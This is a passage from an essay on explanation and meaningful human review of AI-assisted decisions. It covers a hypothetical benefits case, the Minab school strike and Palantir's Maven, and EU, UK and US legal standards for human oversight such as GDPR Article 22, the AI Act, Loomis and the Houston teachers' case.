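Even if the department finds the right person to blame, the claimant may still not know why his payments stopped. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right, whatever their legal rights, to an explanation from institutions that make important decisions about them. She bases this right on their interest in "informed self-advocacy", roughly the ability to look after their own interests when dealing with such institutions.

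This ability concerns both the future and the past. A person who knows how an institution decides can plan accordingly. If the claimant knows that unexplained deposits cause trouble, he can ask his sister to label her transfers. He also needs to know how the department reached a past decision before he can show that it made a mistake or treated him unfairly, and hold it to account.

This argument requires that the information the claimant can use to plan or complain be true. The department does not have to show him a billion multiplications, which would help him do neither. The department may object that fraudsters can use the information too, and this may justify withholding some details of how it detects fraud. But that is a poor reason for refusing to tell a claimant which fact about him led it to stop his payments.

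Suppose the official finds a payslip, stops the payments because of it and tells the claimant so. Her explanation is accurate even if the model flagged the claim for a different reason, and it lets him dispute the payslip or declare his wages in future. It does not tell him why the department examined his claim, which he would need to know if he suspects that the model singled him out because of his ethnicity.

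Now suppose she approves the recommendation because of the score, then looks through the file for a reason to write down and settles on "regular undeclared earnings". This reason may still help him. If he produces the loan agreement and the department takes its stated reason seriously, it will restore his payments. But if the score came mainly from his postcode, the reason misleads him about how to avoid being flagged again, because the model may flag him even after his sister has labelled every transfer. It also hides that nobody examined his claim before stopping his money, which he would need to know to hold the department to account. A reason can justify a decision without having produced it, but only a true account of how the department decided would fully satisfy Vredenburgh's argument.

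The official can partly make up for this by reconsidering the claim. If she rereads the file and is willing to reverse the decision, the reasons she then gives for upholding it can be her real ones, though they cannot explain why the claimant went without money in the meantime.

### The dignity objection

Some people would object even if the department gave a true and complete explanation. They hold that letting a machine decide about a person treats him as an object to sort, when he deserves the attention of someone who can understand what the decision means to him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list a version of this among the main objections to autonomous weapons. They attribute to the Holy See, among others, the view that it is wrong to put a machine, however advanced, in control of life and death.

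One difficulty with this objection is that people can treat each other this way without machines. An official who applies a checklist without paying attention to the claimant gives them no more recognition than a computer would. Some claimants might prefer a machine to an official who humiliates them. A defender of the objection can reply that applying a checklist this way is wrong for the same reason, and that an official can at least be persuaded to pay attention. The objection also seems much stronger when the decision is whether to kill someone than when it is whether someone's earnings exceed a threshold.

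A reviewer answers the dignity objection only if she considers the person affected. If she signs after 35 seconds, she has not considered him, and her signature may add an insult by falsely implying that she has. Reasons she writes afterwards do not answer the objection either, because it concerns how she treated him when she decided. A genuine appeal can give him a proper hearing later, provided he can survive the original decision.

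### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the Iran war, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

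The American military was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, said that Maven combined radar signals, satellite images, communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and suggested how.

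The fullest account of what went wrong comes from a Bloomberg investigation, summarised by Torpey, which drew on interviews with officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They said that American databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls had apparently separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The officials said that some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records. It is unclear why they expected this.

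Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. It noted that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site. These accounts agree that the records were wrong, but they do not establish whether anyone would have checked them more carefully without Maven.

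Maven also ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. He called the strike terrible but said Claude's use had not violated the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision. In October, David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision in this case, but EconoTimes notes that the role of AI remained unresolved.

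The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers said that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had held it since. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither released findings nor directly accepted blame. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

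### What "a human makes the final decision" establishes

If Amodei and Petraeus are right, Maven did not launch the missiles by itself, and at least one person could have stopped them. That may be enough to comply with a company's policy, but we would still not know who that person was, what she saw, how long she had, or whether anything she might have found would have changed the outcome. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise people who mention a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without saying what the human does. They recommend asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. Nobody has published an answer to either question for Minab.

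The pace of the attack gives some reason for doubt. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many people work at once and some prepare targets in advance. But Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for further confirmation, and that work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it once had.

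Reconstructing Maven's reasoning would probably not have saved the school. An officer could have followed every step from the database record to the recommendation and found no fault, because the error was in the record. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. Someone with a reason to look could have checked the outcome in a few minutes without knowing how Maven worked.

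According to press accounts, the targeting process as a whole failed to track the most important fact, that the building no longer belonged to the base. It produced the same recommendation it would have if the building still did. Tracing may also have failed, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had described eight years earlier. Some users apparently relied on Maven to find bad records, while Palantir held that finding them was not its job.

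People were still responsible. Commanders had a duty to find out what Maven checked before relying on it. Others had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm reduction teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the site before the launch. Blaming only Maven would protect everyone who made those choices. Blaming only the officer who gave the final approval could also protect them, by making that officer a moral crumple zone.

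The UN mission assigned responsibility without needing to determine what Maven did. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, and had thereby committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, the failure "went beyond mere negligence".

Palantir has since added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some. They should help Maven's users notice more bad records. But an officer who sees no warning may search less carefully, as radiologists did when an AI system failed to mark a cancer.

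The bereaved families cannot use an explanation to plan for a better decision next time, and no appeal could give their children the consideration they did not receive. The part of Vredenburgh's argument that still applies to them is the need to hold someone to account. For that, they need to know what actually led to the strike, including who relied on Maven and for what, and who approved the target. They could not learn this from a justification written afterwards. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the Pentagon's full report had been nearly complete for months.

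## What does the law require of human review?

Outside war, a person who loses money, work or liberty through an AI-assisted decision often has legal rights against whoever made it, and those rights can depend on what the human reviewer did. European, British and American rules mostly require that the reviewer be able to assess the system's output and change it, not that they understand how the system produced it. Where the rules do require understanding, it is generally of what the system can and cannot do, which a reviewer can have without being able to reconstruct individual decisions.

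### More than a token gesture

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*). An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

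An organisation could evade this rule by having someone approve the system's decisions without reviewing them. European regulators' guidelines therefore require human oversight to be more than a "token gesture", as quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, but she does not have to trace how the system reached its result.

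The Dutch document gives examples of what such a reviewer can contribute. An algorithm may treat a very large payment as a sign of fraud when somebody has misplaced a comma. It may draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is confidential for their protection. A reviewer can correct both mistakes without knowing anything about the model if she may look beyond the data it used. If she is not free to judge which facts matter, the decision may still count as solely automated. The regulator also warns about pressure from above, such as an intermediary telling insurance claims assessors not to find for the policyholder too often. It considers review easier to organise for rule-based systems than for machine learning, but does not rule out meaningful review of machine learning.

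By this standard, an official is meaningfully involved if she can call the claimant's sister and act on the answer, but probably not if she has only 35 seconds for the file, even if her job description gives her full authority.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the standard in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that specialist staff had reviewed the software's findings, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. But the appeal court required Uber to prove that the review was real, and held that the company had not shown the staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained their qualifications and knowledge.

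A later case against Uber was simpler because there was no human review to assess. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, some over suspected fraud and others over low customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). According to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026), Uber is appealing and says people are now involved in these decisions.

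### When the score is the decision

Sometimes the system belongs to one organisation and the reviewer works for another. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. If that were right, nobody could have given the applicant a proper explanation, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

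The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

Under the ruling, how heavily the reviewer relies on the score matters more than whether she signs the decision. But the Court did not say how much reliance is too much, and a high rate of agreement with the score cannot by itself show whether a lender relied on it too heavily. A court can distinguish a careful lender from one that copies the score only if it knows what the lender's staff did with each file and whether anything in the file could have changed their minds.

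A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns what the affected person can find out. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

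The Court thus asks for something close to a faithful explanation and suggests a counterfactual as one way to give it. An explanation that a second model invents to make the refusal sound reasonable would not meet this test. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides what the customer may see. The customer therefore need not be able to reconstruct the decision, but the regulator or court may have to examine much more than she does.

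### The AI Act, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide whether people are entitled to benefits. Article 14 sets out the rules on human oversight.

Its first paragraph requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose of oversight, given in the second paragraph, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The third requires oversight to be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation that uses it.

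The fourth paragraph comes closest to describing the reviewer's job. It lists five things she must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the reviewer must be able to do | What this could mean for the benefits official |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it often misreads identical deposits, and notice if it suddenly flags twice as many claims |
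| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that she may accept a recommendation too readily |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know how often recommendations with a score of 87 have proved right |
| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Keep the payments going |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it | Halt the recommendations after a faulty update |

Clauses (a) and (c) require an understanding of the system's limits and the meaning of its output. An official could satisfy both without knowing how the model weighed the £200 deposits. Clause (b) is the weakest because knowing about automation bias may not prevent it. Wrong suggestions misled even physicians with training in AI.

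The fifth paragraph covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 requires whoever uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

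None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the listed high-risk uses, including benefits decisions. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The amendment did not change the content of the oversight duties. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a critic who finds the Act too demanding complains that the EU had "only bought (itself) more time".

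Article 86 lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them on the basis of a listed system's output, and they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The starting date of this right is less clear, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but covers only systems that the postponed rules define as high-risk.

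Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that organisations can honour a right to explanation when they use complex models. Like Rudin, Douglas objects that explanations produced separately from a complex model only approximate it, and concludes that the right is feasible only when people can interpret the model directly. This objection is weaker against Article 86, which covers the decision as well as the system. But if the official relied on the score alone, the score is the main element of the decision, and the objection applies in full.

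### Britain's rules since February 2026

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the data protection regulator describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

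The new articles in *Rights of the data subject*, a chapter of the UK GDPR, treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health records. To have a system decide disability claims from medical reports, a department would need either explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest.

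A decision that a reviewer merely signs is therefore unlawful in the EU unless an exception applies. In Britain it is often lawful, but the claimant gains the four safeguards.

Under data protection law, a department with barely adequate reviewers owes claimants less than one that openly lets the system decide. Suppose an official approves the recommendation to stop the claimant's payments after glancing at it for 35 seconds. The decision is probably solely automated, so the claimant can demand human intervention. If the official instead reads the file properly and makes an honest mistake, the claimant has no such right under these articles, although he can still use the ordinary benefits appeal.

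Much depends on what "meaningful" requires. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office, lists five criteria. The reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where this can really affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks"
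- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, before it takes effect. Checking an occasional case is not enough, because it leaves the others unreviewed. Building the system does not count as involvement either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

The word "logic" makes this the most demanding of the main European and British tests. If it meant the steps behind each output, nobody could qualify to review a large model, and every decision that relied on one would count as solely automated. The ICO probably means something looser. In one example, which the ICO treats as meaningful involvement, a manager reviews an attendance system's record of an employee's repeated lateness before issuing a warning. But a clocking-in record is easy to understand, so the example doesn't show what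 a reviewer must know about a model that scores fraud. The ICO concedes that reviewers can find profiling hard to explain or challenge fully.

The final guidance may be clearer. The Information Commission, which replaced the ICO in September 2026, still listed it as "forthcoming" that November in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare which kinds of involvement are meaningful. They could use this power to raise the standard or to give legal approval to the 35-second review.

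In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for firmer rules, including a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The report finds that the mere presence of a person is "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention". Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that, under the report's approach, the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must also have the permission, power and time to act on that view.

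Independence is a useful addition to the legal test, because a reviewer with authority and training may still adopt the system's view as her own, as most of the analysts in the farming study did. Those analysts did not notice the influence, so a law that requires independence also needs a way to detect when it is missing. The government had two months to respond to the committee. That deadline passed without commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

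### The duty to inquire

Even when a person is fully involved in a decision, British public law imposes a separate duty to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The duty comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester, in which Lord Diplock applied it to a minister. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish them. He thought the council could not select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. He had not found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

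Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty covers officials who rely on AI. When a system materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far it must inquire depends on the legislation and on how heavily it relies on the system. Suppose a department tested its benefits model only on employees and then used it on self-employed claimants. On Huq's argument, the department could have acted unlawfully by never asking whether the model worked for self-employed people, even if the official read each claimant's file carefully.

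This would require knowledge about the system without requiring anyone to follow its reasoning. The law firm Browne Jacobson takes a similar approach in *AI in local decision making*, warning that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where the key inputs came from, or whether they were relevant and of good quality.

The duty is easy to satisfy, however. Huq cites a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, in which the court explained that the authority itself decides what inquiries to make. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk.

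Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because information about a system's reliability becomes central once an authority relies heavily on the system. That answers Craig when a department has no evidence of the system's reliability, but it is less reassuring when the department has one mediocre test from two years ago, which a court might well find sufficient.

### What American courts let people check

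The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so people have challenged AI-assisted decisions under the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. Two cases from the 2010s reached different results.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, the commercial system that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the developer of COMPAS kept its method secret.

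The court upheld the sentence mainly because Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into his scores, and because the scores had not determined the sentence, which the judge had supported with other reasons. The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required reports containing the scores to carry written warnings. These include warnings that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors and that some studies have raised questions about whether the system disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

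The judge therefore did not have to understand how COMPAS worked, provided she was free to reach her own view. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The warnings do little about this because they alert a judge that scores may be wrong without helping her recognise a wrong one. She may then ignore every score or use the scores as before. Checking the inputs is more useful because it can expose a mistyped conviction, but it cannot show that the system gave a correct conviction too much weight.

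The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. That year, the Kansas Court of Appeals went a little further in *State v. Walls*. It ruled that a man on probation was entitled to see the full risk assessment used to set his supervision level, because a summary had not given him enough to challenge it.

The Houston teachers' case came closest to requiring reconstruction. The school district rated teachers with a system that estimated their effect on pupils' test results, and the district could dismiss teachers with low scores. The private company that calculated the scores kept its method secret, and the teachers' expert could not replicate the scores with the limited access he had. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis was expensive and could change other teachers' scores.

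In May 2017 a federal court in Texas allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. It reasoned that they had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct, and so might lose their jobs by mistake. It rejected their separate argument that the system was too irrational to use at all. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

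The two results differ partly because the authorities used the scores differently. A judge who has other reasons for a sentence can set a score aside, but a teacher whose dismissal rests on the score has nothing else to dispute. The Houston ruling concerned whether the teacher, with an expert's help, could check the calculation, and even that ruling would not have required a head teacher to understand it. An expert who replicated a score would confirm that it followed from the formula, but not that the formula measures good teaching.

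Neither case set a national rule. *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the Texas court never held a trial.

### Who has to prove that the review works?

The European guidelines, the British draft guidance and Article 14, which does not yet apply, all describe what a reviewer must be able to do, but none requires a department to measure whether she succeeds. Suppose a department gives an official training, full authority and eighteen minutes for each file, and records everything she does, but has never tested how many wrong recommendations she catches. She could satisfy all three sets of requirements even if she caught only 10 in 100.

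Under the British draft, organisations should record how a person was involved. Under the AI Act, public bodies will have to describe their oversight arrangements in an impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. The record and the assessment could both be complete and accurate without showing that the official misses nine errors in ten. The Amsterdam court came closer to requiring proof that review works when it held the lack of evidence about staff qualifications and knowledge against Uber. But a highly qualified team may still have approved most of the wrongful deactivations.

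McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that the AI Act requires a competent overseer but nobody explains how to comply with the rule or enforce it. The complaint about enforcement is exaggerated, since the Act provides for large fines, but a regulator will find it hard to fine an organisation for incompetent oversight without a measure of competence. Organisations do not seem to be filling this gap themselves. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

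Lawmakers have some reason not to set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Many decisions have no agreed right answer to score a reviewer against, and a small council may handle too few cases to measure the rate. A rate that is adequate for parking permits would also be far too low for decisions to take away somebody's income. These reasons justify varying the evidence the law requires, but they don't justify requiring none from a department that makes 8,000 benefits decisions a month and could test its reviewers by planting wrong recommendations among them.

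The Joint Committee recommends requiring approval for high-risk systems before anyone uses them, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. A regulator could then ask for reviewers' test results before any claimant loses money.
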